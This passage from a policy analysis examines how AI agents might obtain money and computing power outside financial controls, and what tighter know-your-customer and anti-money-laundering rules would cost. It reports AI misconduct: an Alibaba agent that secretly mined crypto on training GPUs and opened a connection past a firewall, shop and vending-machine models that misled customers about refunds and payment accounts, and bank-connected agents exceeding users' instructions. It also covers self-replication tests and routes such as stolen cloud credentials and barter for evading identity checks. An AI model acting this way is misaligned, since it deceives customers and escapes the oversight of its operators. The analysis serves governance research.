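Players of Valve's shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* could buy keys for $2.49 each to open virtual boxes of weapon decorations, and they could trade the keys with one another. Valve found that fraud networks had begun using the keys to turn their gains into cash, and it believed that nearly all traded or resold keys came from fraud. In October 2019 it made newly bought keys impossible to trade.

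Valve could block trading of new keys without identifying any launderers, because it controlled the only system in which the keys existed. Players could still trade the keys they already had, so the measure worked slowly, but new keys became useless for moving money. A game company can do the same with any credit it issues. An agent would also struggle to find a hosting company that accepts game credits, so it would have to sell them first.

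An agent can use cloud credits directly, without first converting them to money. Cloud providers give new customers trial credit, often worth a few hundred dollars, and start-ups can get $100,000 or more. AI companies also sell prepaid credit for using their models. These credits normally stay with one account, and promotional ones expire, which makes them awkward for a thief to sell.

Criminals have already collected trial accounts on a large scale. The security company Palo Alto Networks linked a group it called Automated Libra to more than 130,000 accounts on cloud platforms. The group automated the sign-ups and, at its peak in November 2022, opened three to five accounts a minute on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It used the free computing mainly to mine cryptocurrency. Each account was worth very little, and a platform could close it as soon as it noticed the mining. An agent that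 had to move to a new account every few days would have to save its work somewhere else each time.

Cloud companies also extend credit by billing customers after they have used the computers. In 2021 Charles Parks of Nebraska obtained about $3.5 million worth of computing from two providers and never paid. He used several names and companies and persuaded the providers to raise his limits and postpone his bills. In August 2025 a court sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

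Parks mined cryptocurrency worth about $970,000, so he got less than 30 cents for every dollar of computing he took. An agent that wanted the computing for itself would avoid that loss. It also wouldn't need to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, so investigators would lose one of their best chances to find the agent.

### Somebody else's account

A stolen cloud account is registered to a real customer and has a working payment method and often a history of large bills. The provider ran its checks on that customer, not on whoever now controls the account.

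In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who had used stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the victims' expense. It called this "LLMjacking" and estimated that a victim could be charged more than $46,000 a day in the worst case, where the attacker uses the models as heavily as the account allows. A small fraction of that usage would be more than enough to keep an agent running.

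Some people also sell access to AI services that they get with other customers' credentials. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and accused them of belonging to a network that collected exposed customer credentials from public sources. According to Microsoft, they used the credentials to get into AI services, including its own, weakened the safeguards and sold access to others. Some of the buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The buyers didn't need a Microsoft account, so a check on Microsoft's customers would have identified only those whose credentials had been taken.

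Agents don't necessarily need such a seller. Those that attacked Hugging Face found leaked credentials themselves.

The main limit on stolen accounts is how long they last. A provider can cancel a key immediately, and Amazon automatically restricts some keys when it finds them on public websites. A victim who normally pays $300 a month will probably notice a bill for $9,000. A large company may take longer to notice the same amount, especially if its own agents' bills are already large and unpredictable.

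### When agents trade work for work

Suppose one agent has spare credit with an AI company and another has translated a large set of documents. The first runs a job for the second and gets the translations in return. No bank, card network or stablecoin issuer sees the exchange, and the AI company sees a customer using prepaid credit.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack also helped one another without payment, but they were largely working towards the same goal, so they were closer to colleagues than to trading partners.

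Barter between strangers requires each side to have what the other wants. Suppose there are 100 kinds of service, and every agent offers one and wants one, chosen at random. The chance that a stranger offers the service an agent wants is 1 in 100, and the chance that it also wants what the agent offers is 1 in 100, so about one stranger in 10,000 is a match.

Software could search 10,000 offers quickly if the agents had a shared directory. It could also find longer loops, in which A works for B, B for C and C for A. Kidney-exchange programmes already use software to find such loops among patients and donors.

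A bigger obstacle to barter may be that agents built on similar models have similar skills. An agent that can write code has little reason to trade for more code. It is more likely to lack computing power, an account with some service or a person's help, and most agents get these from a principal who pays for them. One agent also has to deliver first, and the other may then have no reason to keep its side of the bargain.

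A shared credit token would solve the matching problem. An agent could earn credits from anyone who wanted its work and spend them with anyone else. But an issuer would have to keep the accounts, decide who got new credits and stop agents from spending the same credit twice. The issuer could see every trade and cancel any balance, which would make it a new chokepoint.

Governments already get information from barter exchanges. In the United States, a company that runs one must generally report its members' trades to the tax authorities. Two neighbours who swap a haircut for a repaired fence may also owe tax, but no intermediary reports the trade.

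In May 2013 the authorities shut down Liberty Reserve, a company in Costa Rica that issued its own digital currency and didn't check who its customers were. An undercover investigator had opened an account as "Joe Bogus" of "Completely Made Up City". American prosecutors said the company had more than a million users and had processed about 55 million transactions, almost all of them illegal. The shutdown cut off everyone who held the currency at once, so the authorities didn't need to find the users first.

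Agents could instead use a blockchain token that has no issuer. This would remove the chokepoint, but the token would be worth only what other agents would do for it. To pay a human-owned hosting company, an agent would have to find one that accepts the token, or first exchange the token for something more widely accepted, such as a stablecoin.

### Asking for identification at the cloud provider

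These stores of value are more useful to an agent if it can exchange them for computing power, and companies own most of the computing power that an agent can rent. Know-your-customer checks at cloud providers could therefore replace some of the checks that an agent avoids by using gift cards and barter.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed know-your-customer checks for the United States. Providers would identify customers who use more than a certain amount of computing, report those with a high-risk profile to the government and refuse some of them. These checks suit cloud computing because a provider can cut off a customer's access at any time, whereas a chip is hard to take back once sold.

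Egan and Heim were mainly worried about companies training powerful models, but in a footnote they imagine an AI that spreads like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself. They want providers of computing power to make sure whoever receives it is a legitimate legal entity.

Their threshold would probably miss the developer's agent. If $200 rents an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, for 80 hours, the chip can perform roughly 3 × 10²⁰ operations in that time. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training that used more than 10²⁶ operations, over 300,000 times as many. A threshold low enough to cover the agent would also cover many students and small businesses.

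A later US proposal, the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), had no such threshold for its identity checks. American cloud providers would have to verify foreign customers before opening an account, even for a free trial. They would record the customer's address, payment card or crypto wallet, and the internet addresses used to manage the account, and would make foreign resellers do the same. These records would help an investigator who had traced a harmful agent to a server find out who had rented it.

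The proposal exempts accounts whose customer and beneficial owners are all American. A provider must make a reasonable effort to check this, but Martin could hide behind an American company with an American nominee. An American who rents the server openly would need no further check, whatever the agent did with it. The customer would have to be a person or an organisation, as at a US bank, and not the agent.

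In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the think tank ITIF supported the aim but expected the checks to be ineffective, create new privacy risks and put American providers at a disadvantage.

The Commerce Department doesn't seem to have finished the rule. It was still a proposal in March 2025, and VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a sales-minded post by an identity-checking company, still described the final version as pending in May 2026. The proposal was based on two executive orders, from 2021 and 2023. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but a presidential notice on govinfo, the US government's publications site, still relied on the 2021 order that March.

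### Rules in force in late 2026

The United States has introduced customer checks through its export controls on AI chips. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows certain chip exports to China only if the recipient screens its remote users. A broader rule, covering data centres worldwide, took effect in November. It requires suppliers to get a licence if they know a data centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

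The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chips' computing power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether they have customers from these countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If a data centre refuses to answer, the supplier may have to assume that it does.

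These rules are meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, and they would hardly affect an agent that rents one server for a freelancer in Ohio. Their legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed the bill.

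Some other countries already require broader checks. Since 2022, India has required data centres and cloud providers to record customers' verified names, addresses and phone numbers, and their reasons for using the service, and to keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. Several VPN providers removed their servers from India rather than comply. Chinese cloud companies must verify customers' identities before renting them servers in mainland China. The EU doesn't seem to have a general requirement of this kind.

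Even a strict rule is hard to apply to the way agents buy computing. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that checks designed for a few large customers with long training jobs fit poorly with huge numbers of small, automated requests to a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer refused by one provider can also divide its work among several providers or countries. That paper treats the 2023 order as having required cloud providers to check customers' identities, but the requirement was only proposed.

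Providers could monitor for suspicious use as well as check names. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), monitoring on the necessary scale may not be lawful or affordable. Misuse also might not stand out, since a legitimate customer might use just as much computing to find flaws in its own software.

An identity check at the cloud provider would still be a serious obstacle to an agent opening its own account, whether it planned to pay with a gift card, trial credit or stablecoins. The check would be much less effective against an agent that used a stolen account or traded work for time on another customer's account. In both cases the provider would have verified the name of the account holder, who might not know the agent exists.

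## What agents have earned, taken or opened on their own

Denton's case for financial controls assumes that AI agents can't do much without banks, card networks or exchanges, and can't get access to them without a person's help. Most of the evidence on this comes from tests in which researchers told an agent to make money or rent a server, usually in a simulation. There are few known cases of agents doing such things in the real world without being told to.

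### Tests of identity checks and server rental

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures whether a model could copy itself across the internet. To do this, an agent would need the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), money, a server and a way to keep running there. The tests include passing a know-your-customer check and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

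AISI published its first results in April 2025. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 groups of tests when given ten attempts at each task. On the hardest versions, it did so in only 9 groups. Models could already rent cloud servers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 groups, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These 11 groups also cover tasks such as obtaining the weights and staying on a server, so 60% isn't the success rate for identity checks. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the top models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at copying themselves onto a server and keeping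 access to it.

AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted. But its figures only cover models released by October 2025, and models have improved a lot since then, so this judgement may be out of date. A higher score wouldn't prove that a model could succeed in real conditions, because a simulated bank has no fraud team, and researchers can't lawfully give false documents to a real bank.

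In November 2024, METR considered the broader question of whether agents with nobody in charge could support a large population of copies, and found no decisive barrier. It estimated that agents would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the proceeds of one kind of e-mail fraud, in which criminals pose as a company's managers or suppliers. It expected customer checks to hinder agents from buying chips, but thought they would get round the checks with shell companies. This was an argument about future agents, and nobody had demonstrated it. The e-mail experiment by Findley and colleagues suggests that METR was right about how easy it is to get a shell company, but the company would still need a bank account.

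### Running a shop

An agent that earned money through honest work would attract less attention than one that committed fraud. In spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, filled the shelves.

The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The model sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. In a later round, with newer models and better software, the shop mostly stopped losing money, though staff could still talk the models into bad deals.

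Andon Labs also has a simulated version, in which a model starts with $500, runs a vending machine for a year and is told to end with as much money as possible. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, partly by promising customers refunds that it never paid. That is a profit of about $625 a month, but in reality an agent would need somebody to restock the machine.

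Agents can trade cryptocurrency without handling physical goods. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* explains that this trading is appealing because agents can watch prices and social media continuously and act on them faster than people. Being faster than a person isn't enough to make a profit, though, because trading firms have used fast software for decades.

An agent must also avoid wasting what it earns. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks in which they spent a client's money with simulated sellers. Three models made no payment or budget errors on 79 of the 80 tasks. Nine models fell for a seller's trap at least once, usually by paying a repeat charge or accepting a quote above the list price.

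Chen and colleagues also gave the models 76 research questions and let them buy live data for the answers. Across both parts of the test, estimated waste ranged from $21 per $100 spent for Claude Fable 5.2 to almost $71 for GPT-6 Luna. This includes money spent on poor answers as well as money lost to dishonest sellers. The researchers work for BlockRun, a payments company with an interest in the subject. The models paid in a stablecoin through x402, so they didn't need a card or bank transfer.

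### Taking money from smart contracts

An agent could also steal by exploiting a flaw in a smart contract's code, which may let it empty the contract without having an account anywhere. Researchers can measure a model's ability to do this in dollars by letting it attack a copy of the blockchain, where no real money is at risk.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes linked to Anthropic, built a test called SCONE-bench from 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together robbed 207 of them, for a simulated $550 million. The models could have read about many of these thefts in training, so the researchers looked separately at the 34 that happened after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 succeeded on 19 of these, worth up to $4.6 million.

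These sums probably overstate what an agent could steal. The researchers chose contracts they knew were vulnerable, and two flaws accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. They also gave each agent a million coins to work with, which an ordinary thief would not have.

The same team ran a more realistic test in October 2025, in which Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 searched copies of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's computing cost $3,476, which leaves a profit of $218.

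A real attacker exploited one of the flaws four days later and took about $1,000. The other would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June but about $2,500 in October. The profit figure leaves out the work of the people who built the system and narrowed 9.4 million contracts down to 2,849. However, the computing needed for a successful attack fell by about two thirds in six months.

Results for 2026 models are higher, though the tests differ. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm from 117 smart contract flaws. The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% on the part that measures attacks, compared with 31.9% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits smart contracts, found that at least four of the flaws labelled high-severity couldn't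 be exploited in practice. Four out of 117 wouldn't explain such a large improvement.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 past thefts. The best attack score was 43.7%. An agent running GPT-5.5 took a simulated $57.4 million at a cost of $2.39 per case, or about $480 in all, though some of the thefts may have been in its training data. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview outperformed every other model it evaluated on an updated SCONE-bench.

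No agent seems to have stolen from a smart contract in the real world without a person directing it, though an outsider would have trouble telling if one had. The controls on customers wouldn't apply to the theft itself. In SCONE-bench, the agent had to end up with more ether or BNB, a similar coin, than it started with, and no issuer can freeze either. The agent would need a regulated firm only to buy from a seller who doesn't take crypto.

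### The Alibaba agent that mined crypto

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (March 2026) reported that a research team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, was training an agent called ROME when the company's firewall began to raise alarms about traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected a break-in or a badly configured network. It then checked the alarm times against its training records and found that the alarms had gone off while the agent was running code. The agent had used graphics processors meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency, and had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone get past the firewall. It had not been told to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

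This is probably the best public example of an agent going after money without instructions, but mining crypto doesn't prove that the agent had a plan for the proceeds, since agents try a huge number of actions during this kind of training. It isn't clear how much it mined or whether it could have spent any of it. The account also comes from the team that built the agent.

Mining pays new coins straight to an address, so no bank or exchange could refuse the payment. The agent didn't need to rent the processors either, since it was already running on them. An agent in this position has little reason to mine if it only needs computing power.

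### Hiring people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks such as deliveries or photography. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cites the site's own figure of more than 776,000 sign-ups and notes that the agents usually work for a company or a developer.

Many of the employers may not be agents. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 tasks visible on the site on 20 February, of which 204 came through the ordinary website and 99 through connections meant for software. People can use those connections too, and agents can operate the website through a browser, so these figures don't show how many tasks came from agents.

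Some of the 99 look automated. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, under several names including "Claude". Another offered $90 for the design of a robot body. A person may still have told these agents what to post. Workers couldn't tell whether they were dealing with a person or an agent, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 employers as human, including all those that had used the software connections.

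The typical task offered $25 per worker, but very few places were filled. Mehta and Deshkumar put the share at 0.8%, though their own count of 295 out of 12,049 gives 2.4%. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page as a task required and sent proof, but was neither accepted nor paid.

A few of the tasks involved identity checks. Five that came through the software connections offered people $3 to $5 in crypto to register with a crypto or financial platform and pass its checks, apparently to collect referral bonuses. Another offered $150 for each verified account and drew 35 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar consider this offer a typical way to recruit people to move criminal money.

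An agent could therefore hire someone to pass an identity check, much as it could hire a nominee for a company, though the worker might later empty or close the account. At these prices, it matters much less whether an agent can pass the check itself.

### Accounts that a person had already opened

The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents* covers what an American start-up calls the world's first loan to an AI agent. The company says the agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received stablecoin in a wallet without a custodian. The agent is also supposed to handle the repayments. The company presents agents as its customers, but the agent's human operator had completed the KYC identity check for this loan.

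Other agents use accounts that their users already had. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* summarises an Axios report based on unnamed sources at several banks. The sources said some agents had done things their users hadn't asked for, such as contacting a bank's call centre. Many of the banks are trying to limit such agents to reading account information. If the sources are right, agents are already exceeding their instructions inside the regulated financial system, though with access that customers gave them.

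People are also deliberately giving agents more power over money. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed connections between AI models and financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let an agent carry out transactions as well as read data.

There seems to be no public case of an agent that opened a bank account or registered a company without a person's help. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to open accounts there and apparently failed. Knobel has no example of the humanless company he describes. But the lack of known cases is fairly weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an agent that succeeded would look like any other customer.

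### What it costs to keep an agent running

An agent that escaped its operator's control would need hardware to run on. The illustrative budget below assumes a 730-hour month and an Nvidia H100 chip that rents for $2.50 an hour, the rate behind the earlier figure of 80 hours for $200. Prices vary considerably between providers.

| Rented machine | What could run on it | Cost per hour | Cost per month |
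|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | A compressed model with 70 billion parameters | $2.50 | $1,825 |
| Two H100s | The same model uncompressed | $5 | $3,650 |
| Eight H100s | A compressed model with about a trillion parameters | $20 | $14,600 |

An agent that could do skilled work would probably need the largest machine. It would have to use a model that anyone can download, and AISI estimated in 2025 that such models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. One agent would leave most of the machine idle, so several could share it. If twenty agents shared it, the cost would be $730 a month for each.

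Renting a model from an AI company can cost less. In the October test by Xiao and colleagues, GPT-5 cost an average of $1.22 per run, and each run could last up to an hour. At that rate, an agent running around the clock would cost at least $890 a month. The AI company could also cut the agent off.

The vending-machine profit of $7,500 would pay for the eight-chip machine for about two weeks. The $3.7 million that Opus 4.5 took from contracts in simulation would pay for it for 21 years. An agent doing modest lawful work might therefore struggle to cover its costs, while a single successful theft could cover them for longer than the hardware would last.

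These are some of the smallest amounts at which anti-money-laundering rules take effect:

| Rule | Starts at | One H100, $1,825 a month | Eight H100s, $14,600 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check when a bank account is opened | No minimum | Applies | Applies |
| Sanctions screening | No minimum | Applies | Applies |
| Full sender details on a cross-border transfer (FATF standard) | Above $1,000 | Applies to a single payment | Applies to a single payment |
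| Suspicious-activity report by a US money transmitter, which includes most crypto exchanges | $2,000 | Usually below | Above, if suspicious |
| Suspicious-activity report by a US bank | $5,000 | Below | Above, if suspicious |

The two reporting thresholds set the amounts at which a firm must report a payment that already looks suspicious, though it may report smaller ones. Reaching a threshold doesn't itself make a payment suspicious, and a web company that pays $14,600 a month for servers looks normal.

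Monitoring for large flows of money would probably miss the money spent to keep a single agent running, even a capable one. The identity check applies from the first dollar, but someone else may pass it for the agent.

Monitoring large flows of money would become more useful if the agent multiplied. With twenty agents on each machine, a thousand agents would need 50 machines and $730,000 a month. A bank or hosting company would probably ask about a new customer who spent that much, if most of the money went through one account.

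## What tighter controls cost and whom they shut out

A bank earns enough from a customer who spends $730,000 a month on servers to cover the cost of asking a few questions, but not from the developer who occasionally makes a $200 payment. If regulators expect the bank to question the developer anyway, its cheapest option may be to turn away all such customers. When a financial firm refuses to serve a whole class of customers instead of judging each one, it is called de-risking.

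### Why a bank drops a whole class

A bank that thinks only about money keeps an account if

R > C + p × L

Here R is what the account earns in a year after ordinary running costs, and C is the yearly cost of checking it. The chance that the account gets the bank into serious trouble that year is p, and L is what the trouble would cost in fines, lawyers and lost business. These numbers are invented:

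| Account | R | C | p | L | p × L | Left for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A freelancer's, without an agent | $150 | $20 | 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $10 | $120 |
| The same account, used by an agent | $150 | $120 | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $100 | −$70 |
| A large company's, used by agents | $50,000 | $5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $1,000 | $44,000 |

The agent's account costs more to check because it sets off two alerts a year, and each costs $50 to investigate. The large company is ten times as likely to cause trouble as the freelancer with an agent, but the bank still wants the company's business.

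A fee of $6 a month would turn the $70 loss into a profit of $2. Banks may still prefer to refuse, because they can only guess p for a new kind of customer, and charging a fee is no defence when a regulator asks about a criminal's account. Regulators seldom fine banks for turning away honest people, but they do fine them for accepting criminals. The inequality also leaves out what the account is worth to the developer, who might lose a business without it.

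Some evidence suggests that banks reason this way. The U.S. Treasury (2023) consulted more than three dozen organisations for its *De-risking Strategy* and found that profitability was the main factor in de-risking, influenced by the cost of AML compliance. Thomson Reuters lists other factors from the strategy, including reputation, sanctions and unclear expectations from regulators.

Lawyers for the industry, including the firm Davis Polk, thought the Treasury's strategy downplayed the government's role. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) argues that banks often reject whole groups because they fear criticism from examiners. The disagreement with the Treasury is partly about labels, since the government largely determines C and L, and both reduce profitability.

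### How few alerts are right

Suppose one agent account in 10,000 is harmful. A bank's software flags 90% of the harmful accounts, and it also flags 1% of the honest ones by mistake. In a million agent accounts:

- 100 are harmful, and the software flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 are honest, and the software flags 9,999 of them.

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts, less than 1%, are correct. If the bank froze every flagged account, it would freeze the accounts of about 111 honest customers for each harmful agent it stopped, and it would miss ten other harmful agents.

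Having a person review each alert for $50 would cost about $504,000, or $5,600 for every harmful account the software flagged. That is worth the money if a typical harmful agent does $100,000 of damage, but the bank pays for the review to prevent losses that would fall on someone else. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise 90% of the harmful accounts and clear 95% of the honest ones, the bank closes 81 harmful accounts and 500 honest ones.

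If the bank ran the software every month and its errors were random, about 11% of honest customers would set off an alert at least once a year. But the same unusual customers, such as one whose agent works all night, would probably set off alerts repeatedly.

The software's alerts are right much more often when it checks a narrower group. Suppose a bank checks only accounts that a hosting company has complained about, and one in 100 of those is harmful. In 1,000 such accounts, the software catches nine of the ten harmful ones and wrongly flags about ten others, so nearly half the alerts are right. Nobody knows the real share of harmful agent accounts, but unless it is much higher than one in 10,000, banks would do better to investigate specific complaints than to screen every agent.

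### What happened to remittance companies and charities

Tighter financial controls have shut out remittance companies, which migrants use to send money home, before. These companies handle many small payments to places that banks consider risky. In 2013 Barclays decided to drop most of its money-transfer customers, including Dahabshiil, a big channel for money to Somalia. Dahabshiil got a court order that delayed the closure of its account, and the two companies settled the following year.

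The World Bank surveyed money-transfer companies for the G20 in 2015. Of the companies that replied, 28% had lost access to banking services, as had 45% of the people working as their local agents. About three quarters of the companies without a bank kept operating through other channels. The survey reached fewer than a hundred companies. Those with closed accounts had more reason to reply, so the percentages may be too high.

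According to Just Security, Treasury officials for years sometimes doubted that there was a trend or attributed it to normal market forces, while banks sent complaints back to the Treasury. The 2023 strategy acknowledged the trend and, according to the ABA Banking Journal, found that small and medium-sized money-transfer businesses, charities working in high-risk countries and some foreign financial institutions had the most difficulty. The Paypers lists slower remittances, obstacles to humanitarian aid and the exclusion of low- and middle-income people among the consequences.

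In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, which represents non-profit groups, two thirds of American charities working abroad reported problems with banks. Delayed transfers were much more common than closed accounts. When they couldn't send money through a bank, 42% sometimes carried cash, which is much harder for governments to trace than a bank transfer.

### Who would pay this time

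Small developers would be the first to lose their accounts, because banks earn too little from them to cover the cost of checking them. They also lack the lawyers a large company can use to explain its thousand agents to the bank, so a freelancer with one agent would get only a form letter.

Tighter controls would make it harder for some disabled people to bank independently. An agent can read a banking website aloud, fill in forms and press buttons for somebody who can't see the screen or use a mouse. Websites that try to keep out software already cause trouble for these users, for example by setting picture puzzles that are hard to solve with a screen reader. Without an agent, a customer may have to give their password to a carer, with no cap on what the carer can spend. Disability law in the US and the UK requires businesses to make reasonable adjustments, but it is unclear whether a bank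 must give a customer's agent access.

People with few documents have trouble getting a bank account. The World Bank has estimated that around 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have papers that don't match, for instance because they married, moved or fled. A second check, on the agent, gives a bank another chance to find a mismatch.

The developer might also object to what the bank would learn. A card payment shows $200 paid to a hosting company. Gong's version of "know your agent" would also have the bank ask which instruction led to the payment, and the instruction might be to build a site where a clinic's patients can share complaints. The bank would then have a record of the patients' project, which police could demand or hackers could steal. Even an ordinary payment record may reveal too much about someone who is planning to leave an abusive partner and shares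 a bank account with that partner.

### How much criminal money the rules catch

These costs might be worth paying if the existing rules caught a lot of criminal money. The usual estimates are very low:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), 2011 | Authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the money laundered worldwide, and probably about 0.2% |
| Europol, 2016 | EU countries froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds in 2010–2014 and finally confiscated 1.1% |
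| Interpol, 2025 | 99% of criminal assets remain unrecovered |
| Ronald Pol, 2020 | AML policy takes less than 0.1% of criminal money and costs over a hundred times what authorities recover |

Pol, a New Zealand researcher, compared the roughly $3 billion recovered each year with $3 trillion in criminal proceeds and $300 billion in compliance costs. He said anti-money laundering may be the world's least effective policy experiment.

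All of these figures are uncertain. Researchers estimate criminal proceeds from indirect evidence such as drug surveys and street prices. The Europol percentages compare about €2.4 billion frozen and €1.2 billion confiscated each year with an estimated €110 billion in proceeds. If the true proceeds were half as large, the confiscated share would double but still be only 2.2%. The confiscations also come from all kinds of police work, and bank reports may have played no part in them. Pol's cost figure is also a rough extrapolation.

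Supporters of the rules reasonably reply that money seized is the wrong measure, because the rules may also discourage some crimes, give police evidence about others and force criminals to pay launderers. If a launderer keeps $10 of every $100 and the authorities seize 20 cents, the fee is fifty times as large as the seizure, although it goes to another criminal. The North Korean launderers lost about 12% on some of their swaps. But nobody has measured how many crimes the rules prevent, and supporters can't simply assume that the number is large enough to justify the cost.

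The deterrence argument works for agents whose principal fears a lawsuit or prison. It hardly works for an agent that no one operates, because there is no human to deter. The case for using financial controls on such agents has to rest mainly on intercepting payments, where those controls have their worst record.

Suppose the extra checks cost $10 a year for each of 100 million agent accounts, or $1 billion in all. If one account in 10,000 is harmful and the checks stop a tenth of those, they stop 1,000 agents. To break even, the checks would have to prevent an average of $1 million in damage per agent stopped. If they stopped half of the harmful agents, the average would only need to be $200,000. A fake-invoice scheme might do that much damage, but a small purchasing mistake, such as overpaying for eggs, would not.

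### The American order against debanking

Since 2025, US policy has moved towards limiting refusals of service. In August 2025 President Trump signed *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025), the executive order that Operation Choke Point had helped to provoke. It calls for banking decisions based on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". It defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" as restricting someone's services because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business that the firm disfavours for political reasons. The order creates no right enforceable in court, so a customer who loses an account can't sue under it.

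The order told regulators to stop using "reputation risk", the danger that a customer might embarrass the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation did so in a final rule that took effect in June 2026. They say in the Federal Register (2026) that their reputation ratings didn't help predict which banks would fail. The rule bars the two regulators from pressing banks to close accounts over customers' views or over lawful but politically unpopular business. It doesn't require banks to accept or keep any customer, and the regulators may still criticise how a bank handles illicit finance. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, reports that critics warn the order could weaken safeguards against fraud and money laundering.

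A bank that rejects agents because it can't tell who controls them is therefore probably safe under the order. The order might matter more if an official wanted banks to drop a lawful but unpopular kind of agent, such as one that writes political posts. The official would then need another reason, such as evidence of fraud.

In October 2026 the OCC published its review of the nine largest banks it supervises. According to National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices*, the OCC examined nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. It couldn't determine how common debanking was, but it found vague reputation policies and special restrictions on industries such as coal, firearms and digital assets. CBS News' *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says* reports that WePay, a payment processor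 owned by JPMorgan Chase, closed the accounts of several merchants selling Trump-related items. JPMorgan replied that WePay hadn't met its expectations and no longer operates. Some banks had also turned away Democratic-leaning organisations.

The OCC thought the industry restrictions might have hurt smaller businesses more, while banks made exceptions for lucrative customers, as the inequality would predict. It also cautioned that a bank may have a problem if it excludes small businesses as a class because it lacks the expertise to deal with them. A bank that refused every small customer with an agent because nobody on its staff understood agents would come close to doing this.

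Several states have passed their own laws against debanking, including Florida, Tennessee and Idaho, according to Mondaq's *Federal And State Efforts Intensify Focus On 'Debanking'*. National Law Review reports that such laws led many banks to replace outright bans on industries with a "heightened" risk label and extra checks. That is fairer to a large firearms maker, but the extra checks are why the developer's account loses money, so these laws could leave small customers no better off. Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank "Debanking Activities"* (2026) reports that the OCC is considering further rules, as well as guidance on applying AML law to particular customers according to their risk. The guidance could help small accounts more than the rules would, because it might reduce C.

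### Small accounts with small checks

A bank can also offer a more limited account with fewer checks. India has "small accounts" for people without the usual documents. A customer can open one with a photograph and a signature or thumbprint, but can't hold more than 50,000 rupees or withdraw more than 10,000 rupees (a little over $100) a month. That wouldn't pay for the developer's server, but a similar account with a limit of $200 a month would.

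Whether a capped account is profitable for a bank depends on its supervisors. Suppose the cap lowers R to $80 and p × L to $20. If supervisors also let the bank cut its spending on checks to $40, it makes $20 a year. If it still has to spend $120, it loses $60 and won't offer the account. FATF updated its guidance on financial inclusion in 2025 to encourage proportionate checks, after changing its Recommendation 1 to promote simpler measures where the risk is low. It is hard to show that the risk is low for agents, because there is hardly any data on the accounts they use.

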